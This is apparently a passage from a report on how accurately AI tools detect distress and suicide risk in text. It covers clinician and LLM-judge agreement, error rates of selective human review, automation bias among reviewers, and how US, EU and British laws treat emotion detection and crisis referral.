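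Suppose a platform screens 100,000 messages a day and flags 500, of which reviewers confirm 300. The reviewers also read 1,000 of the 99,500 unflagged messages, chosen at random, and find two missed cases. Scaled up, that is about 199 missed cases a day, so sensitivity is 300 out of 499, or 60%. Because this estimate relies on only two missed cases, the true sensitivity could be from about 29% to 93%. If the reviewers read 10,000 unflagged messages and found 20 missed cases, the range would narrow to 49% to 71%.

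Reviewers can save time by reading more of the messages that scored just below the threshold, as long as they correct for this when they extrapolate from the sample. They still need some of the lowest-scoring messages, since one like the message about the dog might be among them. Mixing flagged and unflagged messages without marking which is which also helps, because a reviewer who knows that the software didn't flag a message may read it less carefully. The psychologists who checked Ash read only conversations that a language model had flagged, so they had no sample of unflagged ones.

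### Agreement among clinicians in the VERA-MH validation

Expert review also depends on the experts being right. Researchers rarely have an outcome to check expert judgements against, so they usually measure whether experts agree with each other.

VERA-MH is an automated test of how chatbots respond to simulated users at risk of suicide, scored by a language-model judge. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared the judge's scores with those of six clinicians. Ten simulated users, each played by three different models, talked to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, for a total of 90 conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of AI. Each rating was best practice, suboptimal, potentially very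 harmful, or not relevant.

The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with more than two raters.

| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with each other | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the clinicians' majority view | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o with the clinicians' majority view | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 with the clinicians' majority view | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the clinicians' majority view | 0.77 |

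Bentley and colleagues had set 0.70 as the minimum for reliable agreement, and the clinicians and all four judges met it. The judges' slightly higher figures do not mean that they were better than clinicians, because a majority view is easier to match than one person's. Out of 1,350 comparisons each, GPT-4o disagreed with individual clinicians in 232 and the clinicians disagreed with each other in 229.

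The judges were less reliable at finding the worst behaviour. Most clinicians saw "high potential for harm" in 106 cases. GPT-5.2 found 90 of these (85%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 82 (77%). Sonnet had the highest alpha of the four judges but missed the largest number of these cases, so a developer who chose a judge by overall agreement would have chosen the wrong one for safety.

All three clinicians gave the same rating in 75% of cases. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two extremes. This is partly because one harmful item on the scoring form, such as failing to give a crisis line, is enough to change a rating from the best to the worst.

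Agreement might be lower among other clinicians, because all six worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and received training beforehand and feedback during the study. Their ratings of the simulated users also show how hard it is to judge risk from text. They matched the intended level of risk 72% of the time, and when they did not, they nearly always rated it lower. Either the models played the users as less desperate than instructed or the clinicians missed some of the signs. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

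### Three psychiatrists who disagreed

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, found much weaker agreement. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages on eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between replies rather than from the raters, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 count as poor.

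The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies involving hallucinations, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and least about those involving ADHD. The difference was modest, with ratings deviating by an average of 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD. Low correlations can also arise when most replies are of similar quality, because raters have little real difference to detect.

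Much of the disagreement was about what a chatbot should do. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 because the replies did not explicitly remind the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a reply a 4, the first nearly always gave it a 2.

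By a standard formula, averaging the scores of eight or nine such psychiatrists would raise the reliability from 0.27 to about 0.75, which counts as excellent. Jafari and colleagues object that averaging incompatible standards may produce a standard that no psychiatrist holds. This objection is convincing for the disclaimer, because a score of 3 would be halfway between "this reply is fine" and "this reply lacks something essential", and a developer could not tell from it whether to add the disclaimer.

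The VERA-MH form avoids this dispute by specifying that never mentioning being an AI is suboptimal for a chatbot but unlikely to cause harm. Such concrete items are probably one reason the clinicians agreed more, along with their training and shared employer. But raters can apply a rule consistently even if it is wrong. Although high agreement shows that the instructions are clear, a developer still needs people with different views to help write them.

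### What disagreement means for an accuracy target

In the VERA-MH study, two clinicians gave the same rating about 83% of the time. A system that judged exactly like one of them would score about 83% against another's labels. The clinicians themselves would miss a 95% target, and a system that reached it might only have learned one clinician's habits. An accuracy target therefore means little without the score that a second expert would get on the same cases.

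Labelling errors do even more damage when true cases are rare. Suppose experts label messages from a population in which 0.15% are true cases, and they recognise 90% of the true cases and 99% of the others. Only about 12% of the messages they label as cases would be true cases, by the arithmetic used earlier for a detector. A perfect detector would flag only that 12% of the labelled cases, so its sensitivity would appear to be 12%. Before calculating sensitivity, a developer should have several experts recheck every message that the first one labelled as a case. Developers can also use a language model to find doubtful labels for people to recheck, as Niu and colleagues did with GPT-4.

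Some cases will stay disputed, as many did when experts compared emotion words in EXPRESS. For distress, it is better to record a split vote than to report only the majority view. If one clinician in three sees a danger, that is a good reason to think the probability of danger is above the 1% assumed earlier for showing a help banner, though it need not be 33%. The same vote would be a weak basis for calling the police.

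Experts may be wrong about what a person will do even when they all agree. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance.

### Finding errors in a chatbot's replies

Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, tested how well language-model judges find two kinds of error in mental health replies. A hallucination is a false statement presented as fact, such as a claim about a made-up drug. An omission is important information left out, such as a crisis line in a reply to someone who mentions self-harm. In the team's dataset, hallucinations appeared in 87 (2%) of the 4,418 replies labelled for them, and omissions in 124 (4%) of the 3,368 labelled for them.

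GPT-4o-mini was right about whether a reply contained a hallucination about 54% of the time. It raised no false alarms but found just 9% of the hallucinations. These figures fit a test in which half the replies contained a hallucination, so a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 50%. GPT-5 was 94% accurate but found only 15% of the hallucinations. Its test evidently contained far fewer of them, and a judge that never flagged anything would have scored higher still.

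Hussain and colleagues then broke the judgement into smaller questions that they designed with experts. A language model rated each reply on points such as whether it contradicted itself, named things that might not exist, used vague language or sounded professional. A small classifier learned to combine these ratings.

| Method | F1, hallucinations | F1, omissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.17 | 0.60 |
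| Simple text statistics | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Expert-designed features | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Most of the large improvement over the judge on hallucinations did not require expert knowledge. A classifier that used only text statistics, such as reply length and the number of hedging words, scored 0.66, and the expert-designed features added only 0.06. For omissions, the expert-designed features added 0.10, but GPT-5 did better than the classifier with or without them when it judged a balanced sample directly, with an F1 of 0.68, or 0.70 after seeing two examples.

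The paper's sample must have been close to balanced, because an accuracy of 75% and a precision of 77% are not possible together when only 2% of replies contain a hallucination. The paper nevertheless presents these scores as results under realistic conditions. The classifier found 67% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 20% of the good replies. With hallucinations in 2% of replies, only about 6% of its flags would be correct. It could help choose replies for an expert to read but could not replace the expert.

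People found the task hard too. Nine licensed mental health providers had an average F1 of 0.43, compared with 0.62 for 17 patients and 0.67 for 15 members of the public. These scores show that a clinical licence is not enough to qualify someone as a reviewer, so reviewers need testing on the errors they will have to find. The scores do not show that patients are better reviewers than clinicians, because the groups were small, the team had excluded everyone who scored below 0.2, and people from several groups had supplied the reference labels.

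### Selective review, step by step

In selective review, experts see only the cases that the system is unsure about. The simplest version, which Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, uses a single confidence level:

1. The system gives each case a label and a confidence, such as "no risk, 0.93".
2. The developer calibrates the confidence on labelled cases, so that it matches how often the labels are right.
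3. The developer chooses a minimum confidence. The system decides the cases at or above it and passes the rest to an expert.
4. The developer measures coverage, which is the share of cases that the system decides alone, and how many of those decisions are wrong.

A higher minimum lowers coverage, but it should also leave fewer errors because the experts see more of the cases that the system would have got wrong.

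The number of reviewers needed each day is the daily volume times the share referred times the minutes per case, divided by the minutes one person can review in a day. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), people took 5 to 10 minutes to assess a conversation with ten alternative replies. Reviewing one conversation for risk is a different task, but six minutes is plausible. At that rate, a reviewer who can read for six hours a day can review 60 cases.

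Suppose a support tool handles 50,000 conversations a day and would misjudge 500 of them on its own. The error counts below are invented.

| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Cases referred | Errors referred | Errors that escape | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99% | 500 | 200 | 300 | 9 |
| 0.80 | 98% | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 17 |
| 0.90 | 95% | 2,500 | 375 | 125 | 42 |
| 0.99 | 80% | 10,000 | 450 | 50 | 167 |

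At a minimum of 0.80, the tool refers 2% of conversations, which requires 17 reviewers every day of the year. If each works 220 days a year, the company has to employ about 28. If each case took 10 minutes, it would need about 46. It would need even more to answer quickly at night, when there may be too few cases to keep a full shift busy.

Each added reviewer catches fewer errors as the minimum rises. Going from 17 to 42 reviewers catches 75 more errors a day, or three per added reviewer. Going from 42 to 167 catches another 75, or 0.6 per added reviewer. These figures also assume that reviewers correct every error they see.

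### Why confident errors escape

Even a well-calibrated system makes confident errors. With a minimum confidence of 0.80, the tool in the example decides 49,000 conversations and gets 99.6% of them right. The other 0.4% are 200 errors that no reviewer is due to check, and the people who wrote those conversations may get no help.

Messages with missed cues are especially likely to escape review, because a cue the system does not detect does not lower its confidence. For example, a classifier might label the message about the dog "no risk" with a confidence of 0.98, and the message would then reach a reviewer only if the minimum confidence were set above 0.98.

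A model's confidence can also be a poor guide to which of its answers are wrong. Xu and colleagues combined GPT-5-mini's answers with those of people recruited online, on tasks such as checking facts, reading long texts and detecting deception. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time, and referring its uncertain cases to people raised accuracy to only 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so referring exactly those questions could have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence could not identify them. Clinicians reviewing messages in their own field might improve accuracy more than these participants did, but only if they received the messages the model had misjudged.

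A developer can reduce the problem by also referring cases to an expert for other reasons, such as when a second, different classifier disagrees with the first or when the user showed signs of risk last week. Some confident errors would still get through, and the only way to estimate how many is to have experts review a random sample of the cases the system decided alone.

### When reviewers accept the machine's mistake

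Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. Most recent experiments involve doctors making a diagnosis, and none of those described here tested people who review messages for suicide risk.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin diseases. The physicians then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in only 65% of cases (31 of 48). Physicians who thought that a source supported the model's wrong answer kept their own in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The sources may not have caused this difference, because physicians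 already convinced by the model's answer might have been more likely to think that the sources supported it.

Training does not remove automation bias. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented patients. They could consult advice from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the patients contained deliberate errors. These doctors' diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than those of the other half, whose advice was correct for all six patients. That gap probably overstates the harm from bad advice, because the comparison group had correct advice and the trial had no group without advice.

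Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an older experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

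The bias is sometimes weaker. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above 25%. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, while correct advice led them to fix a wrong answer in only 29. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger, though it did not make the bias more frequent. Larger errors under time pressure matter for reviewers with 60 cases a day.

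In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary medical practice, doctors who had a chatbot's assessment wrote notes that were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors without one. This is somewhat reassuring, because the doctors who had the assessment evidently did not just copy it. But comparing the notes cannot show whether they noticed when it was wrong.

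The way software presents its answer may help. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide first. This is easy to arrange for reviewers of flagged posts, but it is not a complete solution, because the physicians in the skin disease study had also answered first.

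Another option is to show arguments for and against several answers. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 people who reported illegal posts in a simulated social media feed. Some saw one suggested legal category with a reason, while others saw arguments for and against several categories. The second group chose the right category more often when the AI was wrong, but the first group was faster when it was right. The participants were ordinary users, so professional moderators may behave differently. The extra time is probably worth it for rare but serious decisions.

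### The case for mandatory review and the case against

Reviewers can stop a mistaken alert before it reaches a parent or the police, especially if they can read earlier messages or ask the person a question. Review also means that someone is responsible for the decision and can explain it later. It helps most when an action is intrusive and can wait a few minutes.

A person with the same information as the software may still not correct its mistakes. The counts published by Chanda and colleagues imply that the model was right in 87.5% of cases. The physicians, using their judgement, were right in 82.6%, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial from that year in which doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone, and Medical Economics reports a review of 52 studies with a similar result. The task in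 these studies was mostly to interpret information that was already available, so they are stronger evidence against relying on a reviewer who sees only the message and the software's classification than against relying on one who can find out more.

Review takes time, which someone in immediate danger may not have. A helpline banner can appear at once, and holding it for approval would delay help to prevent a minor mistake. Approving every reply would also be a lot of work. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and clinics found that AI drafts often missed clinical context and could add to doctors' editing work.

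Users also lose privacy when staff read their conversations, and most of these users are not in danger. If 12% of flags are correct and staff read 1,000 flagged conversations a day, 880 of them are false alarms. Showing the reviewer only the flagged sentence would protect privacy better, but it would remove the context that makes a human check useful. There is little evidence on how users feel about staff reading their conversations. In the scoping review *Clinicians’ Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI*, data privacy was clinicians' most prominent concern, but they worried mainly about who would store and own the data, not about staff reading it.

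Review can also look safer than it is. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors checked AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, yet they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty ones unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error. A company could truthfully say that a doctor had approved every one of those messages. A law requiring a person to check each output would not prevent this unless it also required evidence that the checks work.

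*Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* suggests presenting the software's output as a draft that a clinician must confirm or edit. This makes approval more deliberate, but people can come to press the confirm button out of habit. A high approval rate could mean either that the software is good or that reviewers have stopped checking it.

A company can find out which by adding known errors to the queue without pointing them out to the reviewers. These should include dangerous messages labelled "no risk", because reviewers who see mostly false alarms may learn to expect that answer. If the reviewers catch 20 of 30 added errors, they miss about a third. In the selective review example, missing a third of the 300 errors referred each day would let through 300 of the tool's 500 daily errors, instead of 200.

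## What laws, regulators and professional bodies require

Lawmakers rarely specify how well human reviewers must perform, so a reviewer who misses a third of the errors in the queue could still satisfy most rules that require human review. None of the laws in the table sets a minimum sensitivity, specificity or precision for software that infers emotion or detects distress.

| Law | Applies from | Errors it addresses | Human check |
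|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | February 2024 | Mistaken moderation, through published error rates and a right to complain | Only for complaints |
| Illinois's therapy Act | August 2025 | None by name, because it bans uses instead | Yes for treatment plans, but no check makes emotion detection lawful |
| New York's companion chatbot law | November 2025 | Failing to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help | No |
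| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Failing to refer, and producing harmful content about suicide | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | December 2027 at the earliest | Inaccuracy, bias and over-reliance on the system | Yes |
| Medical device law, US and Britain | Already in force | Depends on the product | Depends on the product |

### Illinois: a ban on detecting emotions

The strictest of these laws is the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. Legislators passed it unanimously, according to the state's professional regulator, IDFPR (2025). IDFPR can fine violators up to $10,000.

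The Act bars anyone from offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. These professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing, notes and similar support, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own, or "detect emotions or mental states".

A therapist may use an AI-drafted treatment plan after reviewing and approving it. The clause on detecting emotions has no such exception, so a therapist cannot comply by using more accurate software or checking its output.

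Read literally, this clause could rule out a useful safeguard. Cerebral's software flagged possible crisis messages for specialists to read, and most of the flags were correct. An Illinois therapist who used similar software would arguably be letting AI detect a mental state, even if the therapist read every flagged message. The Act permits AI to look for trends in anonymised data, subject to professional review, but a therapist can't act on a warning about a suicidal client without knowing who the client is. A court might read the clause more narrowly, perhaps as a ban on leaving the judgement to AI. The Act's definition of a licensed professional also excludes physicians, so the clause seems to bind a psychologist but not a psychiatrist in the same clinic.

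The Act's reach over chatbots that people use on their own is less clear. It defines therapy as services that "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, which could describe a chatbot that comforts people. However, it exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, and the maker of a general chatbot can argue that it never offered any. People in Illinois could still discuss mental health problems with ChatGPT, but the Associated Press reported in September 2025 that those who downloaded Ash saw a message blaming the law for making the app unavailable.

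### California and New York: a duty to refer

California and New York regulate companion chatbots, systems that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. Both states allow them but require a procedure for users in danger.

New York's law requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm in what users write, and a notice that refers users who express them to a crisis service. California's SB 243 bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details.

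New York's law defines AI companions to include systems that use "emotional recognition algorithms", a term that covers sentiment analysis of text as well as analysis of voices and faces. The law requires companions to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, but it does not require them to identify emotions correctly.

Neither law sets a detection rate. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a review published by the maker of a wellbeing app, cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. If a companion chatbot did as badly in New York, a court would have to decide whether its operator had made reasonable efforts. In California, compliance would depend largely on what counts as expressing a suicidal thought. The message about the dog might not count, so an operator could miss it and still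 comply.

Both laws penalise missed referrals but not needless ones, which encourages operators to set a low threshold. Suppose a lower threshold raised sensitivity from 80% to 90% and cut specificity from 99.9% to 99% among the million users in the earlier example. The system would identify 150 more of the 1,500 people at risk and show about 9,000 more needless banners. The extra detections probably justify that many needless banners, though they would not justify that many needless calls to the police, which neither law requires.

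From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals, like Facebook's count of welfare checks, will not show how many were false alarms or how many people in danger the software missed.

The laws also differ in who can enforce them. In California, users can sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that injures them. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day.

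### The EU AI Act and typed text

The EU AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work and in education and treats it as high-risk elsewhere, but its definition covers only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of moving. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned practices give the analysis of written text as an example of what the ban does not cover. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would also exclude typed text from the high-risk rules for emotion recognition.

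Both documents give the example of software that identifies the style or tone of an article. That is very different from a chatbot that infers a user's despair, but the reasoning depends on the type of data, so it should apply to the chatbot too. The draft adds that language-based AI companions are not specifically high-risk, though one that infers emotions from voice or video calls could be. It also says that the rules on biometric categorisation do not cover a moderation tool that scans text and pictures.

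A chatbot that infers sadness from a person's shaky voice is therefore performing emotion recognition under the Act, but one that infers the same emotion from typed words is not, unless it also analyses the rhythm of the typing. Employers may not use software to detect signs of depression in employees' voices, because the medical exception covers only certified medical devices, not general monitoring of wellbeing. The ban does not cover software that searches the same employees' messages for signs of depression, though data protection and employment rules may.

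The Act's preamble criticises emotion recognition for its limited reliability, lack of specificity and poor generalisation across cultures and situations. Emotion recognition from text has these problems too. SpanEmo's false detection of anger in African American English is a failure to generalise, and labelling someone "anxious" when they are "panicked" is a lack of specificity. Intrusiveness is a better reason to distinguish text from biometric data, since people choose their words more deliberately than their facial expressions, but this reason is weaker when someone writes in a crisis.

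According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a text system can still be high-risk if it is a product, such as a medical device, that needs an independent assessment before sale. The Act also lists as high-risk any system that prioritises emergency calls or sorts emergency patients by urgency. Software that ranks people waiting for a crisis line might fall into that group, depending on whether the service counts as emergency care.

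General chatbots are the hardest to classify. According to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system could count as high-risk if its documentation does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself exempt a system from the rules, because it does not change the system's purpose.

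Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it, understand its limits and resist automation bias. These duties would help a hospital choose between two products, but the provider initially decides what level of accuracy is appropriate.

The duties do not apply yet because, according to Cooley, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Hogan Lovells. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026).

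Other EU laws apply in the meantime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system the AI Act permits may still be unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR gives extra protection to health data, which very likely includes an inference that someone is suicidal. A developer would therefore need a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, to make that inference, even if it were accurate.

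### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to regulating accuracy. Article 15 requires all but small online services to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must describe the tools' purpose, safeguards, accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms must report twice a year and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.

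The article does not prescribe a formula for the error rate, and the choice of formula can change the result greatly. In the earlier example of a platform that screens 100,000 messages a day, the software raises 200 false alarms and misses about 199 cases, so it is wrong on 0.4% of all messages. But 40% of its flags are wrong, and it misses 40% of the true cases. A company could publish only the 0.4% figure and mislead readers about how well the software works.

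Reporting results by language would still miss some differences between groups. A single figure for English, for example, would not show the gap in false alarms for anger between African American English and other English. To find such gaps, a regulator would have to require results by dialect or user group.

Article 15 may also not cover distress detection. The Act defines content moderation as action against content that is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. On Facebook, a post about the writer's own suicidal thoughts is usually neither illegal nor against the terms, so using software to find such posts and offer help is arguably not content moderation. If the platform restricts the post under its rules, using the software does count as moderation, and the duty to report applies.

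A writer whose post is restricted also has some rights. If a platform removes or demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, Article 17 requires the platform to explain the decision. This would help a writer who had not noticed that fewer people were seeing the post. Under Article 20, the writer then has at least six months to complain. The platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", not by automated means alone.

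Article 20 requires human involvement only after the software has acted and someone has objected. The staff involved must be "appropriately qualified" but need not have clinical training, so the person who reviews a post about self-harm may know the platform's rules well but little about suicide. Article 20 also does not cover welfare checks, because calling the police restricts neither the post nor the account.

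### Medical device rules in the United States and Britain

Medical device regulators can examine accuracy in detail, but usually only if the maker intends the product for a medical purpose. A developer who claims that a chatbot treats depression needs to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but one who offers a similar chatbot for coping with stress may be selling a general wellness product, which the FDA mostly leaves alone.

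In November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The agency had not authorised any at the time. It asked the committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, and then riskier versions, such as one available without a prescription. The FDA asked what evidence a maker should provide before launch, what monitoring was needed afterwards and what role human professionals should have. Moen notes that the committee also addressed the detection of suicidal thoughts. Its advice does not bind the FDA.

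The FDA's later steps have been more general. In December 2025 it announced TEMPO, a pilot that lets selected makers of digital devices, including some for mental health, supply them before full authorisation if they collect data on patient outcomes. The pilot could provide evidence from real use, which tests with simulated users cannot. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on wellness products and on software that advises clinicians, but did not set an accuracy level for detecting distress.

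British rules are similar. In February 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance telling developers of digital mental health technology to determine whether their product has a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a condition, and whether it does enough to count as a medical device. An app that only displays a leaflet about anxiety would not count, but an AI system that assesses a user's symptoms and recommends treatment probably would.

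The risk class then determines who checks the evidence. Makers of the lowest-risk devices can declare their own compliance, while an independent body must check devices in higher classes. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on what to use, also expects evidence of diagnostic accuracy from tools that diagnose. Neither organisation sets a general minimum accuracy, which is reasonable because the accuracy a tool needs depends on how it is used.

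The drawback is that oversight depends largely on how the maker describes the product. If two apps ran the same model with the same threshold, a medical regulator might review only the one whose maker mentions depression.

### Systems outside the specific rules

Several systems described earlier fall into the gaps between these laws. General laws on privacy, consumer protection and negligence may still apply to them, but they contain no specific duty to test for missed cues or false alarms:

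- A general chatbot in the EU that infers a user's mood from typed words and adjusts its tone. It must tell users that they are dealing with AI, but the rules on emotion recognition do not apply.
- Suicide-risk detection on a social platform in the United States. The main federal health privacy law covers health care providers and insurers, not social media companies, and no federal law requires the platform to publish its error rate or have a person review a flag.
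- A wellness app in Britain or the United States that makes no medical claim and does not act as a companion.
- The alert to a chosen contact in ChatGPT. OpenAI has people review each case because its own policy requires it, and it could change that policy.

The last two gaps are the most worrying because each involves people who brought their troubles to the product. Chatbot laws that require only showing a helpline also let companies decide how to handle more intrusive responses, where mistakes do the most harm.

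### Standards that researchers and professional bodies propose

Researchers have proposed standards that would cover some of these gaps. The framework by Arnaout and colleagues, based on their review of 135 papers, sets different requirements for tools that assess people, tools that intervene and tools that summarise information for professionals. For every type, it requires evidence that the tool does its job, does so consistently, works in practice and keeps working as users and language change.

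An assessment tool's scores should match other measures of the same condition and differ from measures of other conditions. In one study that Arnaout and colleagues discuss, language-based scores for depression and worry correlated well with standard questionnaires, at 0.60 to 0.79. But when the researchers combined the models, the scores for the two conditions correlated with each other at 0.88 to 0.95. This means the tool was much better at detecting that someone was unwell than at distinguishing depression from worry.

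Developers have to check that an intervention works for different groups. In a field study of 15,531 people, a tool that helped users reframe negative thoughts reduced negative emotion for most of them but worked less well for teenagers aged 13 to 17, a difference that an average over all users would have hidden. Simpler, more casual wording made the tool more helpful to the teenagers without making it worse for others.

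A tool that synthesises information for professionals should save them time or improve their decisions without leaving out safety-critical details. Arnaout and colleagues list suicide-risk classification as assessment but a dashboard that flags risk for clinicians as information synthesis, even though the same classifier could power both. A developer could therefore emphasise the time the dashboard saves and pay less attention to how many people in danger it misses.

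The framework also calls for different evidence at each stage of development. At the first stage, tests on existing data show only that an idea is feasible. At the second, experts and users should evaluate the tool. At the third, before deployment, the developer should study its safety, fairness and long-term effects in the setting where it will run. Of 60 papers the team sampled, 68% were at the first stage, 32% at the second and none at the third. This is unsurprising for research papers, but it means that a company cannot cite them to support a launch.

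Arnaout and colleagues acknowledge that they do not provide detailed metrics. A developer can use their framework to identify which kinds of evidence are missing, but not to decide whether a sensitivity of 80% is enough.

Professional bodies have focused more on what should happen to a person in distress. The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) and three partner organisations held an event on AI during the World Health Assembly in May 2026. The event's press release, IASP's *Global Health Leaders Call for Suicide Prevention to be Embedded in AI* (2026), criticises current AI governance for not adequately reflecting the evidence on suicide prevention.

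IASP's *Online Safety, AI and Suicide Prevention at WHA79* (2026) includes among its priorities a properly funded handoff to a trained person, in place of a disclaimer or a list of hotlines. This goes well beyond the laws of California and New York, which a company can satisfy with a notice. Margaret Meagher of Crisis Text Line warned at the event that AI tools already send people to crisis services without coordination, clinical standards or funding for those services. A rule that increases referrals could therefore lengthen the wait for everyone unless someone also pays for more counsellors. Saisha M of the Mariwala Health Initiative added that referrals have limited value where there is no working health system.

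These priorities are not a formal IASP position. In May 2026, IASP's *Policy Positions* listed subjects such as decriminalisation and funding, but not AI. IASP's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* has since described a taskforce whose work includes developing position statements.

In June 2025, an American Psychological Association (APA) advisory on AI and adolescents called for safeguards in systems that imitate human relationships and for features that prevent manipulation, according to eMHIC's *Safeguarding youth and adolescents in the age of AI chatbots*. Another APA advisory, in November 2025, warned people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychological treatment and called for better evidence and regulation. Neither IASP nor the APA has proposed a minimum accuracy for detecting distress.

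### Prohibition or conditional use

In March 2026, three Irish bodies representing 14,300 mental health professionals called for a ban on AI "therapy". The College of Psychiatrists of Ireland, Irish Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy and Psychological Society of Ireland (2026) argued that AI "therapy" could never adequately replace a human therapist and had already been involved in several high-profile deaths by suicide.

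A ban is practical to enforce because a regulator can check whether a company advertises therapy without testing its software, which may soon change. It also puts the burden on the developer, whereas products now often reach millions of people before anyone has measured their errors. The evidence on reviewers strengthens the case for a ban, since allowing AI under supervision offers little protection if the supervisors approve most of its mistakes.

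The case for conditional use is that people may have no better alternative. The Mood Disorders Society of Canada's *MDSC Statement on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security* describes long waits, unaffordable care, and a shortage of services in northern and remote communities. Someone there who loses access to a chatbot may get no help at all, or may turn to a general chatbot that the ban does not cover. Suicide Prevention Australia therefore favours a transparency and accreditation scheme for technology companies.

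Utah has tried something similar with its law on mental health chatbots, in force since May 2025. The law gives developers a legal defence if they meet certain conditions. One is to test the chatbot before launch, and regularly afterwards, to ensure that it poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed professional would. This is closer to a performance standard than the other state laws are. It is also realistic not to require perfection, because therapists miss danger too, as Sophie Rottenberg's did. However, nobody has good figures on how often they miss it, so a developer could choose an estimate that favours its chatbot.

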